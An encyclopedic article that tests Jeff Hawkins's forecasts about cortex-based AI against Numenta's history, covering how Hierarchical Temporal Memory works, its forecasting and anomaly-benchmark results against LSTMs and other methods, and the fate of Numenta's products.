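# Numenta and Hierarchical Temporal Memory: testing Jeff Hawkins's forecast that AI would be built on the cortex

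## What Hawkins predicted, and the company he founded to prove it

Numenta is a California company that Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded in 2005 to turn Hawkins's theory of the brain into software. Hawkins, an engineer, had already designed the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s, and started Palm Computing and Handspring. His theory concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which handles perception, language and planning. He presented it to general readers in *On Intelligence* (2004), written in his voice with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He predicted that intelligent machines would come from working out how the neocortex computes, and that the artificial intelligence methods of the day would not produce them.

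One of the approaches Hawkins rejected was the artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, became the dominant form of AI in the 2010s.

Hawkins called his theory the memory-prediction framework. In this theory, the senses send the cortex constantly changing patterns, and each region of the cortex stores sequences of them. When a familiar sequence begins again, the region predicts what comes next by recalling the rest. The regions form a hierarchy. A region that recognises a sequence passes a stable label for it up to the next level, so a higher region can keep representing the same melody while the notes change in the regions below. Predictions travel down the hierarchy, and unexpected input travels up until it reaches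 a region that can interpret it. On this account, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road and brakes for a child not yet in view is recalling how such sequences usually continue.

The book's appendix lists eleven predictions for neuroscientists to test. Cells in every area of the cortex, including the areas that first receive signals from the senses, should become active in anticipation of an event. Some cells in the upper layers should respond to an unexpected input and stay silent for an expected one. Hawkins thought the theory could hardly survive unless neurons responded to precise, sparse patterns of input on their thin branches, but he wrote that several of the other predictions could fail without disproving it.

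### Four claims in one forecast

Hawkins's forecast rests on the common-algorithm claim, which he stated in 2004: "There is a single powerful algorithm implemented by every region of cortex." Neuroscientists would confirm it by describing one learning procedure and finding it at work in areas as different as those for sight, movement and language, and would refute it by finding that those areas depend on different procedures.

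The decoding claim is that people can work out this algorithm within years, not generations. Hawkins wrote in the same book that with the right framework "we can decipher the details of how the brain works". He used to ask audiences at neuroscience conferences how long a working theory of the cortex would take. About 5 per cent answered five to ten years; most of the others split evenly between ten to fifty years and fifty to two hundred. "I side with the optimists," he wrote. The claim succeeds only if neuroscientists outside Numenta have tested the resulting theory and accept it.

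At Numenta's launch, Hawkins made his boldest claim that software built on the cortical algorithm would outperform other AI. *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain* (Singer, 2005) quoted him on problems "for which no other known solutions exist", among them general machine vision, language understanding and robotics. By March 2014 the large internet companies had taken up deep learning, and Hawkins complained in The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014) that "it's not a brain theory". He argued that researchers had reduced vision to recognizing still pictures and had thrown away the part that matters, change over time, because the eyes and the world keep moving.

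He had a point that year. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, told The Register that most deep learning work assumed an unchanging representation, and Andrew Ng, who had left Google, said researchers had not yet found a satisfactory way to learn from sequences. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer whom Google had hired the year before, praised Hawkins's insights into the brain but called his algorithms "disappointing" so far. Hawkins's claim of superiority succeeds if cortical software beats other methods on tests that both camps accept, and fails if other methods solve the named problems first.

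Finally, Hawkins claimed that nobody can build fully intelligent machines without understanding the brain. In 2004 he wrote that "we have to first understand how the brain thinks", and that the scientific frameworks behind AI and neural networks were "not the right ones" for the job. The abstract of a 2010 talk at the Beckman Institute also puts understanding the principles of the brain before building machines. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said that fully intelligent machines would have to wait "until we understand how the human brain works". Hinton held the opposite view. He wanted to "stick with things that actually work", make them more like the brain, and notice when that helped.

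One weakness of the necessity claim as a forecast is that Hawkins measured intelligence by "the predictive ability of a hierarchical memory" and not by behaviour. Taken strictly, this makes the claim true by definition, since a machine that did everything a person can do by some other means would not count as intelligent. The only fair test is what machines can do, and Hawkins himself named suitable tasks. In 2004 he imagined intelligent machines that would drive cars, work out how proteins fold and discover mathematical proofs, and in 2019 he looked forward to "super mathematicians". The claim is wrong if AI built without a theory of the cortex does this kind of work across many fields, and it holds if such AI stops improving until ideas from the brain restart its progress.

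### The dates and their hedges

Hawkins was wary of timetables but offered some anyway. In a lecture in Montreal, while he was running a brain research institute, he said he expected intelligent machines to begin with "very simple and mundane things", according to the McGill Reporter. In chapter 8 of *On Intelligence*, he warned that anyone who pretends to know the coming years in detail is sure to fail. Yet he ended the chapter by writing that, if enough people worked on the problem, useful prototypes and simulations of the cortex might be possible "within just a few years". He also hoped that intelligent machines would be among the most exciting fields in science and technology in ten years. In the epilogue, he predicted without hedging that the "Intels and Microsofts" of an industry built on hierarchical memories "will be started sometime within the next ten years".

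The second of these is most sensibly read as being about machines that work on the principles of the cortex, since those are the subject of the chapter. If "intelligent machines" meant AI of any sort, a boom in the methods Hawkins rejected would fulfil the prediction.

In December 2014, at the iHuman conference in San Mateo, California, Hawkins became much more definite. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said. It is unclear what he meant by "this". 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim*, a blog post that credits the trade paper EE Times, took him to be predicting computers that could think and reason in five years. The Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now* gave the same interpretation in nearly the same words, so the two reports are not independent. Neither quotes Hawkins promising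 such a computer. In the longest quotation, just before the forecast, he talks about the principles of the neocortex and how much remained to learn about biology. Elsewhere in the talk, he described his work as trying to "reverse engineer the neocortex".

The five years therefore probably referred to decoding the cortex. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who spoke at the same event, took them to refer to the reverse engineering in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. But the EE Times passage he copied out also mentions "enlightened machines in the next five years", so at least one reporter understood the forecast to include the machines themselves. The quoted sentences may also not have been consecutive in the talk.

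The 2019 forecast is easier to establish because a transcript exists. Lex Fridman asked how far away "solving intelligence" was. Hawkins replied that he felt he had already passed the decisive step. If over the next five years he could persuade other people that his ideas were right, and show machine learning researchers that they should pay attention, he said, "then we're definitely in an under 20 year time frame". If he failed or was wrong, he did not know how long it would take, "but it's not 50 years". He never said whether the 20 years ended with a finished theory or with working machines, though Fridman's question and Hawkins's comparison with the spread of electric cars both suggest machines. Later he said he expected true machine intelligence in his lifetime, and added "20 years, you never know".

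| Statement | Falls due | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful prototypes and cortical simulations (2004) | About 2008 | A program modelled on the cortex does a useful job | Only demonstrations, or nothing |
| Intelligent machines a hot field (2004) | 2014 | Cortex-based machines draw wide research and investment | The excitement goes to other methods |
| "Intels and Microsofts" of hierarchical memory started (2004) | 2014 | A firm founded by then comes to lead a large industry of this kind | No such industry forms |
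| AI and neural network frameworks "not the right ones" (2004) | No date | Their descendants stall short of general ability | Their descendants do the tasks Hawkins listed |
| "Finish this off" (2014) | December 2019 | A complete and tested account of the cortical algorithm | Major parts still missing or untested |
| "Under 20 year time frame" (2019) | 2039, if others took up the ideas by 2024 | Intelligent machines built on cortical principles | No such machines, although others took up the ideas |

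Under the condition in the last row, only the looser limit of 50 years applies if few people took up Hawkins's ideas by 2024.

### One algorithm or many?

The case for a common algorithm starts with anatomy. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that every part of the cortex is probably doing the same thing, because the cortex looks so similar everywhere, with the same layers and vertical columns of cells. On this view, an area is visual because its input comes from the eyes.

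Hawkins and Blakeslee cited experiments to support this. Surgeons rerouted the signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally processes hearing, and working visual pathways developed there. Pieces of rat visual cortex, moved around the time of birth to a region for touch, came to process touch. People blind from birth use visual cortex to read braille. Hawkins also pointed to the part of the human visual cortex that specialises in letters and digits. He argued that this specialisation must be learned, because writing is too recent for a dedicated region to have evolved.

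This shows that young cortex can learn from unfamiliar input. It is weaker evidence that every area learns by the same rule, since a family of related algorithms could produce the same results. The anatomy is also not quite uniform. The primary visual cortex of primates has far more neurons per square millimetre than most other areas, the layer that receives sensory input elsewhere is thin or hard to find in motor cortex, and one widely used map divides each hemisphere into 180 areas. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins accepted that the circuit varies from place to place and that some scientists find a common algorithm hard to believe, but he called the evidence for it "overwhelming".

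A defender can reasonably say that the variations are different settings of one algorithm, much as a single training method can produce networks of many shapes. But then examining tissue can't settle the question. Someone has to specify the algorithm and then find it running in areas that differ.

Hawkins proposed to copy only the neocortex because he assigned intelligence to it, and drives, emotions and basic behaviours to the evolutionarily older parts of the brain. But the neocortex constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, the basal ganglia help select actions, and forming new memories of events depends on the hippocampus. Birds can do some impressive problem-solving without a layered neocortex, using a related structure called the pallium. A system that only learns patterns also has no basis for preferring one outcome to another, so its goals must come from something else.

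The most promising reply moves the boundary. It groups the cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum into one learning system that starts life with very little knowledge, and assigns goals to older structures such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. This preserves Hawkins's central idea that a compact set of learning rules underlies skills from sight to mathematics, but leaves more to decode than he allowed for.

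If the common-algorithm claim is right, it is more plausible that one general method can work well on many kinds of data. But that does not favour Hawkins's software over anyone else's, because neural network researchers also use one training procedure for pictures, sound and text.

### From the Redwood institute to Numenta

Hawkins had wanted to work on the brain since 1979, when he read an issue of *Scientific American* devoted to it. He proposed a brain research group to his employer, Intel, but its chief scientist, Ted Hoff, doubted that anyone could understand the brain in the foreseeable future. MIT turned down his application in 1981. He then went into business. While at Handspring, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had created his companies mainly to develop his ideas about intelligence, and that he planned to spend the money on brain research.

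He began with the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a private non-profit laboratory in Menlo Park, California. According to the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *History*, the institute was founded in April 2002 and funded by the Strauss-Hawkins Trust. At the institute, George and Hawkins developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), the software model based on the theory. But according to The New York Times (2018), Hawkins could not get a lab full of academics to concentrate on his theory. The institute's list of ten achievements supports this. Two of them, the book and HTM, are Hawkins's, and most of the others are separate projects by his colleagues, on subjects such as the timing of nerve signals and the coding of natural images. One colleague, Bruno Olshausen, worked with David Field of Cornell on a critical analysis of how much anyone understood about the primary visual cortex.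 In July 2005 the institute was donated to the University of California, Berkeley, and most of its staff moved there.

By then Numenta was four months old. It launched on 24 March 2005, also in Menlo Park, with Dubinsky as chief executive, as she had been at Palm Computing and Handspring. Hawkins provided the theory and stayed on as chief technology officer of palmOne, the handheld computer maker. George, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, became principal engineer. He had been extending the theory mathematically and implementing it in software since 2003, according to Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005).

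The first money came from the founders, board members and close associates. In 2018 Hawkins was still paying for most of the company's work, and he would not tell The New York Times how much he had spent.

Numenta planned to leave applications to outside developers. Singer reported that it would sell software tools and support and license its intellectual property. It was preparing a toolkit so that these developers could fit HTM to their own problems, and it promised to build a community around them. Dubinsky warned that commercial products might take several years. Hawkins was less careful than he had been the year before. In the book he had said that smart cars and machines that understand language and vision seemed possible, but added that he was not saying anyone would definitely build them. At the launch he said Numenta had "the opportunity" to solve the problems of vision and language,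 and he added robotics, which the book had described as slow to improve.

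## How HTM works and how well it predicts

Numenta used the name HTM for two quite different designs. George and Hawkins built the first as a tree of identical nodes. Each node learned which patterns in its input tend to occur together and stored their usual order as Markov chains, which give the probability of each next pattern based on the current one. According to *Generating Adaptive Behaviour within a Memory-Prediction Framework*, the nodes passed probabilities between levels of the tree using Bayesian belief propagation, which allows higher nodes to resolve ambiguous evidence from lower ones. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009), George and Hawkins proposed how circuits in the cortex might carry out these calculations, and used the result to model an illusion in which people see edges that are not in the picture.

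Around 2010, Numenta replaced this design with the cortical learning algorithm (CLA), which models individual cells and learns from a stream of data one record at a time. The published tests of HTM on streaming data used the CLA.

### From a number to a prediction

The CLA works on sparse distributed representations, which are long lists of bits with only a few per cent switched on. Each active bit carries part of the meaning. An encoder first turns the raw data into bits. For a number, it switches on a run of neighbouring bits and slides the run along as the number grows, so that similar numbers get overlapping codes. *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (Struye and Latré, 2020) gives an example with runs of five bits, in which the codes for 1 and 3 overlap, as do those for 3 and 6, but those for 1 and 6 do not.

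The next stage, the spatial pooler, converts each input into a pattern with the same small number of active bits. It has 2,048 columns, each linked at random to about half of the encoder's bits. Each link, or synapse, has a "permanence" between 0 and 1 and carries a signal only if its permanence reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The 2 per cent of columns that receive the most signals, about 40, switch on. These columns then raise the permanence of their synapses to active bits and lower that of their other synapses, so they respond more readily to similar inputs. There are about 2.4 × 10^84 ways to choose 40 columns out of 2,048, and two random choices share less than one column on average.

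The temporal memory adds a record of what came before by dividing each column into 32 cells, which all respond to the same input but have different connections to other cells. Each cell groups these connections into segments. If more than 15 working synapses on one segment come from active cells, the cell enters a predictive state. It does not fire yet, but if its column is among the winners at the next step, it fires first and silences the other cells in the column. If a winning column has no cell in the predictive state, all 32 cells fire in a burst that marks the input as unexpected.

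Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, started each new synapse at a permanence of 0.21. When a segment predicts correctly, its synapses from cells that were active one step earlier gain 0.1 and its other synapses lose 0.1. A new synapse therefore begins to work after three reinforcements. When a segment predicts wrongly, its synapses lose only 0.01 each, so a single failure has little effect. After a burst, the program picks one cell in each column to learn the new context.

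Suppose the data contains two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. C alone does not determine whether D or Y comes next. Before any learning, B activates all 1,280 cells in its 40 columns. After learning, B still activates the same 40 columns, but one set of cells fires if A came first and another if X did. Each set connects to different cells in C's columns, which lead to a prediction of D or Y. With one active cell per column, the 40 columns can represent up to 32^40 contexts, or about 10^60. If B arrives with nothing before it, its columns burst and both sets of cells fire. When C follows, the system predicts both D and Y.

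A recurrent neural network handles the same problem by carrying a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Backpropagation measures the error in the network's output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it over many earlier steps, and changes the weights to reduce it. In the temporal memory, each synapse changes according to the activity of the cells it joins, without reference to an overall error, and the system processes each record only once. But Numenta still needed an ordinary one-layer neural network, trained to reduce its own errors, to turn the cells' activity into a numerical forecast.

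Despite its name, the system had no hierarchy. Cui and colleagues modelled a single region of the cortex and left out feedback from higher ones. The model's 65,536 simplified cells represented a small part of one of the cortex's six layers.

### The taxi test and its replication

Numenta designed and ran the first test itself. Cui and colleagues counted New York taxi passengers in half-hour intervals and had each program predict the count two and a half hours ahead. The strongest alternative to HTM was long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards. HTM and the LSTM also received the time of day and the day of the week. The researchers also tested two simpler kinds of neural network (an echo state network and an extreme learning machine) and ARIMA, a standard statistical method. They tuned the neural networks by hand but left HTM at the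 settings from an earlier experiment.

HTM and LSTM performed about equally well, and much better than the others. Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, later rescaled the errors so that 1 is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the count from 24 hours earlier. On this scale, HTM's error was 0.455 and LSTM's was 0.461. For both, the average error was about 8 per cent of average demand.

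Cui and colleagues then altered the data, cutting weekday morning traffic and raising late-evening traffic, both by 20 per cent. HTM's error fell back in about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer. This is good evidence that HTM adapts quickly, but the LSTM's slower recovery was partly due to how they trained it. They retrained it once a week on up to 6,000 past records, almost 18 weeks of data, so the old pattern could stay in its training set for months. In their experiments with artificial sequences, an LSTM that learned at every step also recovered quickly from a change, though it never reached perfect accuracy.

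Struye and Latré reran the taxi test on the same data, using Numenta's own code for HTM. They found that the original LSTM network restarted with an empty state after each retraining, which made its forecasts erratic until the state built up again. Fixing this fault and modernising the training cut LSTM's error by about a quarter. They then tried at least a thousand combinations of LSTM settings for each way of feeding in the data. They also tried to tune HTM but couldn't improve it.

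| Program | Error (naive forecast = 1) | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| HTM in Numenta's configuration | 0.515 | 276 |
| HTM without temporal memory | 0.478 | 72 |
| HTM without spatial pooler | 0.777 | 511 |
| HTM without either | 0.695 | 24 |
| LSTM tuned for accuracy | 0.324 | 483 |
| LSTM tuned for speed | 0.331 | 50 |

Struye and Latré calculated the errors in the table on a longer stretch of data than Numenta used, and they also corrected a small leak of future information into HTM. The best LSTM's error is 32 per cent lower than the best HTM's. This slightly overstates LSTM's advantage, because they chose its settings using about six weeks of the data on which they then scored it. On later data only, LSTM's error was still 27 per cent lower.

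The result for the temporal memory is worse for Hawkins, because that part of the program implements his theory of sequences. Switching it off made the forecasts more accurate. When Struye and Latré gave it extra training on the early data, the error fell to 0.478, which only matched the version without it and took 11 times as long.

They also concluded that HTM can't find daily and weekly patterns unless it is given the day and time. Without them, its error rose to 1.93, compared with 0.364 for LSTM. The experiment doesn't justify that conclusion, because they used a version of HTM without temporal memory, which has no record of earlier counts and so was bound to fail.

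The taxi data is a poor test of any program's sequence memory, so Numenta's original tie with LSTM is weak evidence of how well either program remembers sequences. The most accurate LSTM received the last 75 counts all at once and carried no state from one forecast to the next. An ordinary network with no memory did equally well when given the same input.

HTM's temporal memory does work on sequences that require earlier context to predict. Cui and colleagues generated artificial sequences whose endings depended on their first elements, and separated the sequences with random symbols. HTM learned to predict every ending, even when it had to carry the context across 100 steps, and removing up to 30 per cent of its cells did not reduce its accuracy. But when a random symbol replaced one element inside a sequence, HTM lost the context and its accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent. LSTM handled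 such errors slightly better if they were present throughout training. LSTM also learned an artificial grammar perfectly, while HTM reached 98.4 per cent.

In one outside test, HTM's continuous learning did save the user some data preparation, although LSTM gave better forecasts once that preparation was done. Struye and Latré used hourly counts of comments on Reddit, which grew from a few hundred in 2007 to more than 50,000 in 2015. HTM needed only a wider range of output values to reach an error of 0.541. The LSTM that had done best on the taxi data scored 0.948, hardly better than the naive forecast. When they rescaled the data separately in each successive window, the LSTM's error fell to 0.311.

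### A benchmark made by one of the contestants

Numenta's product Grok used HTM to detect anomalies. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the company's test for anomaly detectors, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. It has 58 files with about 365,000 readings from servers, industrial machines, social media and other sources. Some of the data is artificial. People labelled the anomalies under written rules. A detector gets the first 15 per cent of each file to learn what is normal, and then must judge each reading without using later ones.

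Each anomaly has a window around it. The windows in a file together cover 10 per cent of its length. Only the first detection in a window counts, and an earlier one earns more. With equal weights for hits and false alarms, a detection at position y scores

2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where y is negative inside the window, zero at its end and positive after it. An early detection earns almost 1 point, one at the end earns nothing, and a false alarm long after the window costs almost 1 point. A missed window carries a fixed penalty. The standard profile sets the weights so that random alarms on 10 per cent of readings would average zero, while two other profiles punish false alarms or misses more heavily. Finally, the total is rescaled so that a detector that never reports anything gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

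HTM compares each reading with its predictions to get a raw anomaly score between 0 and 1. It then calculates an "anomaly likelihood", which measures how unusual that score is given the average and spread of recent scores. HTM won a 2015 comparison with 64.7 points, against 47.1 for a program from Twitter and 35.7 for Etsy's Skyline. In the temperature record of a large industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that came before a catastrophic failure.

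Lavin and Ahmad set each program's alarm threshold to the value that gave the best score on the whole benchmark, which left no unseen data for a final test. Because of that tuning, a detector that produced random numbers scored 16.8. The rivals were also weak. Neither was a recurrent network, and Twitter's program needs the length of the data's repeating cycle in advance, which Lavin and Ahmad set to 150 readings although the files ranged from server loads to social media. Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, note that the program works only on seasonal data.

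Numenta did publish the data and code and invite competitors. It also used the benchmark to develop HTM, writing in Domino's *Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* that the benchmark allowed it to "test and improve our own algorithm". Ecosyste.ms' *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* reproduces a later version of the company's scoreboard.

| Detector | Standard score in 2015 | Later scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| ARTime | not entered | 74.9 |
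| Numenta HTM | 64.7 | 69.7 to 70.5 |
| CAD OSE | not entered | 69.9 |
| KNN CAD | not entered | 58.0 |
| Relative Entropy | not entered | 54.6 |
| HTM without anomaly likelihood | not reported | 53.6 |
| Twitter | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Etsy Skyline | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Random | 16.8 | 11.0 |

ARTime, an outside entry, leads under two of the three scoring profiles. Under the third, which penalizes false alarms most, CAD OSE, from a 2016 competition, is ahead of both ARTime and HTM. In *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark*, a post on Numenta's forum, the writer praised the company for adding the result quickly.

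About 16 of HTM's points come from the anomaly likelihood, a simple statistical step that isn't based on the cortex. Without it, HTM scores below several other methods on the list. That comparison is slightly unfair to HTM, since the other methods may have finishing steps of their own, but it leaves unclear how much of HTM's win comes from the brain model.

Felix Andrews, an outside developer who had written his own version of HTM, looked into this in *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016). He was sympathetic and called Numenta's result "the first example I have seen of HTM doing something useful". His version scored 64.6, compared with 65.3 for Numenta's at the time. Its temporal memory predicted the next input from the current one alone, so it could not have distinguished A-B-C-D from X-B-C-Y. Restoring the usual 32 cells per column lowered the score. Andrews acknowledged that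 his program might have subtle faults, but his finding fits what Struye and Latré saw with the taxi data.

### Disputes over the scoring and the data

Outside researchers began criticising the scoring rule soon after it appeared. Two early critics, Singh and Olinsky, objected that it needs a window size fixed in advance, is ambiguous in places, relies on unexplained constants and has no lower limit, according to Tatbul and colleagues' *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018). *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) reports that Singh and Olinsky also showed that the rule rewards avoiding false alarms too much and lets a detector miss many anomalies. Andrews, by contrast, thought the rule penalises false alarms too little. By his reckoning, one detection under the standard profile makes up for about 20 of them. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series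 Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds that false alarms far from any anomaly lower the score by nearly the same amount whether they are bunched or scattered, although an analyst might dismiss a bunch in one go. These problems make small gaps, such as the one between HTM and CAD OSE, hard to interpret, but they are less likely to explain a lead of almost 18 points over Twitter's program.

The labels and the data are a bigger problem. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) picked out the anomalies in most of Numenta's examples with one line of code per example, using only basic operations such as averages and differences. They wrote each line knowing where the anomalies were, so these are not working detectors. But finding anomalies this obvious can't show that a program needs a model of the cortex.

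They also examined the taxi data, which Numenta had reused in the benchmark with five labelled anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. The "marathon" anomaly was due to the clocks changing that day. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A program that detected these events would lose points for false alarms. They advised researchers to abandon the benchmark, along with similar ones from Yahoo and NASA, and to discount papers that rely on them. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) endorses their judgement that most of the popular data sets are unsuitable.

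If Wu and Keogh are right, HTM's early win and its later loss to ARTime are both weak evidence of how well it detects anomalies. They also knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning beats much simpler methods at finding anomalies in time series.

On streaming data, these tests give little support to Hawkins's claim that HTM is superior. HTM's one convincing strength is that it adapts without retraining. In forecasting, a well-tuned LSTM clearly beat it on both data sets Struye and Latré tried. In anomaly detection, its best result comes from a benchmark that Numenta designed and leading critics reject.

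These tests used streams of single numbers or symbols, and a system without the hierarchy Hawkins's theory calls for. None of them covered the problems he named in 2005, such as vision and language. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether HTM could handle speech or video, and suggested combining it with deep networks as one possible way forward.

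## The products, the open-source release and the industry that grew instead

Numenta first applied HTM to images, before turning to streams of numbers. In March 2007 it released the first version of the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC), the toolkit it had promised outside developers. *Jeff Hawkins' Cortex Sim Platform Available* (UnreasonableMan, 2007), a post on the technology site Slashdot, reported that developers could download it free, with the source code for the algorithms. An early version had already recognised handwritten letters and told stick-figure dogs from stick-figure cats. Numenta called the 2007 version a "Research Release", according to *"Research Release" of Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing* (Modha, 2007).

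According to ecoustics, the first commercial application of HTM was Vitamin D Video, made by a small company whose founders had also worked at Palm. It searched hours of security footage for people. VentureBeat's *Demo: Numenta and Vitamin D want to bring us out of the dark ages of computer video* (2009) described how a user could ask for only the clips in which someone had loitered near the mailbox. The founders showed the program at a technology conference in September 2009, where Numenta demonstrated a program that could tell photographs of two of the organisers apart.

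Vitamin D launched the program in 2010 but ran out of money to develop it, according to CocoonTech's *Vitamin D*. In 2013 another start-up, Sighthound, bought the assets and sold the program under its own name, at about $60 for the basic version and $250 for the professional one. Sighthound (2013) announced that intelligence agencies around the world were still using the original. Hawkins had forecast useful prototypes within "just a few years" of 2004, and this one arrived only slightly late. But it did only a narrow job, and it almost certainly ran on the first HTM design, which Numenta was already replacing.

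Dileep George, who had built that first design, left in 2010 and founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix, again to develop AI from principles of the brain. Vicarious raised far more than Numenta ever reported, a total of $250 million according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. Its investors included Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2017 its researchers published a vision system in *Science* that learned from few examples to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots.

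Vicarious later became a supplier of industrial robots. In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics company, agreed to buy the business, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory (Intrinsic, *Mission momentum*). In *Import AI 293*, Clark (2022) called Vicarious's split "slightly strange" for a laboratory that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. Intrinsic joined Google in February 2026 and now plans to use Gemini, Google's family of neural network models, in its robotics platform.

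### Grok, the product and the company

Numenta's first product was Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's later chatbot. *Grok Visualization Look & Feel*, a company design presentation from about late 2011, describes it as a "category defining, once-in-a-decade product". It was meant to let people without statistical training make predictions from their own data and trade predictions in a marketplace. The presentation lists ten competitors, including IBM, SAS and Google.

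By December 2012 Grok was a cloud service that took in steady feeds of data, such as thermostat readings and web clicks, according to The New York Times' *Jeff Hawkins Develops a Brainy Big Data Company* (2012). A few customers in advertising, video processing and energy management were testing it. One used it to predict a building's energy consumption for each of the next 24 hours. VentureBeat reported that Grok had improved these customers' "top-line performance" by at least 10 per cent, but gave no baseline. Numenta had a new chief executive, Rami Branitzky from the software company SAP, and planned to start selling in the first half of 2013.

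Those plans went badly. Branitzky left in August 2013 and Dubinsky took over again. That autumn she explained the problems in a newsletter, and Taylor, who ran Numenta's open-source community, passed it on to the community's mailing list. Customers were interested, Dubinsky wrote, but many had no clean stream of data to feed into Grok and found it hard to fit the results into their business. She did not blame the algorithm, but some customers would probably have made the effort if Grok's predictions had been much better than those of simpler tools, and there is little evidence in the published tests that they were.

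Numenta responded by narrowing the product to one kind of data. The new Grok monitored servers that customers rented from Amazon Web Services and raised an alert when their activity was unusual. Amazon supplied readings every five minutes in a form the program could use directly. "It's taken a long time," Dubinsky admitted in *After nine years of research, Numenta finally has apps*, a July 2014 VentureBeat interview.

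Numenta began selling the monitoring product in Amazon's online marketplace in March 2014. Gigaom, a technology news site, called this "a pretty sharp pivot" for a company that had talked of predicting failures in any system. It added that users could see their results only on Android devices, and that many rival services already did similar work. The article survives as Ciencia en Canoa's *Numenta, Jeff Hawkins' AI startup, is now only about learning your AWS patterns* (2014).

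In August 2015 Numenta handed the Grok application and brand to Avik Partners, a new company run by the software entrepreneur Casey Kindiger. Avik received a broad licence to HTM, and Numenta took a minority stake in Avik. Dubinsky said that Numenta could not pursue every market itself and would license its technology as research institutions do. The announcement of the deal gives no sales figures or customer numbers for Grok. Another licensee, Cortical.io, used HTM for software that processes language.

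Avik relaunched Grok that October as an online service for managing computer systems, according to Vizard (2015), in *Avik Partners Unfurls Machine Learning Service to Optimize IT Operations*. The platform now has the name Droma, as ONUG, an association for corporate network managers, records. The word "Grok" therefore had several meanings over the years:

| Period | What "Grok" meant | Who owned it |
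|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 to May 2013 | A general prediction service | Numenta |
| May 2013 to March 2014 | The product, and also the company, which had renamed itself Grok Solutions | The same company, which kept "Numenta" for its open-source project |
| March 2014 to August 2015 | A monitor for Amazon servers, and an example application for stocks | Numenta, under its old name again |
| From August 2015 | The server monitor and its successors | Avik, a separate company |

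After that Numenta largely gave up selling software. *Jeff Hawkins Is Finally Ready to Explain His Brain Research* (The New York Times, 2018) reported that the company had "settled into a single project", explaining the neocortex and then reverse engineering it. Because Hawkins put in his own money, the company did not have to find customers. When Numenta returned to the market in August 2023 with products from its later work on deep learning, it called them its "first commercial products".

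### Opening the code

In June 2013 Numenta released the cortical learning algorithm as open-source software, again under the name NuPIC. The company explained that it had described the algorithm in a white paper, which volunteers translated into seven languages, and that readers had asked for the code. *Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC)* (SeH, 2013) reproduces this explanation. The release also suited Hawkins's aim of making Numenta "a catalyst for machine intelligence". He described a catalyst as something that speeds up a reaction a thousandfold or more without being consumed, in a profile from The Register that Ciencia en Canoa reposted as *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014).

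Numenta released NuPIC under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires anyone who distributes a program built from it to publish that program's source. Some developers realised that they could run NuPIC as an online service and publish nothing, because their customers never received a copy. Numenta therefore planned to move to the Affero version of the licence, which also covers online services. In June 2015 it also made its Grok applications open source.

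The community was active but small. In *Brains Data Machine Intelligence*, a slide deck from the Grok Solutions period, Hawkins counted 73 contributors and 311 mailing-list subscribers, and named IBM and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among those involved. The company held hackathons and ran its own product on the same code it gave away.

Numenta had stopped actively developing the software by the late 2010s. In its description of the software, it told users to expect "minor releases only", and it has since archived the code as "nupic-legacy". Outsiders had several years to try the algorithm for free on any problem they liked. If it had been far better than the alternatives, some of them should have noticed.

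### Who built what Hawkins had imagined

Hawkins opened the same slides with a line usually credited to Bill Gates, that a breakthrough in machine learning would be "worth 10 Microsofts". An industry on that scale formed around neural networks instead. By March 2014, when The Register published its interview with Hawkins, Google had bought DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton's start-up DNNresearch, and Facebook had hired the neural network researcher Yann LeCun.

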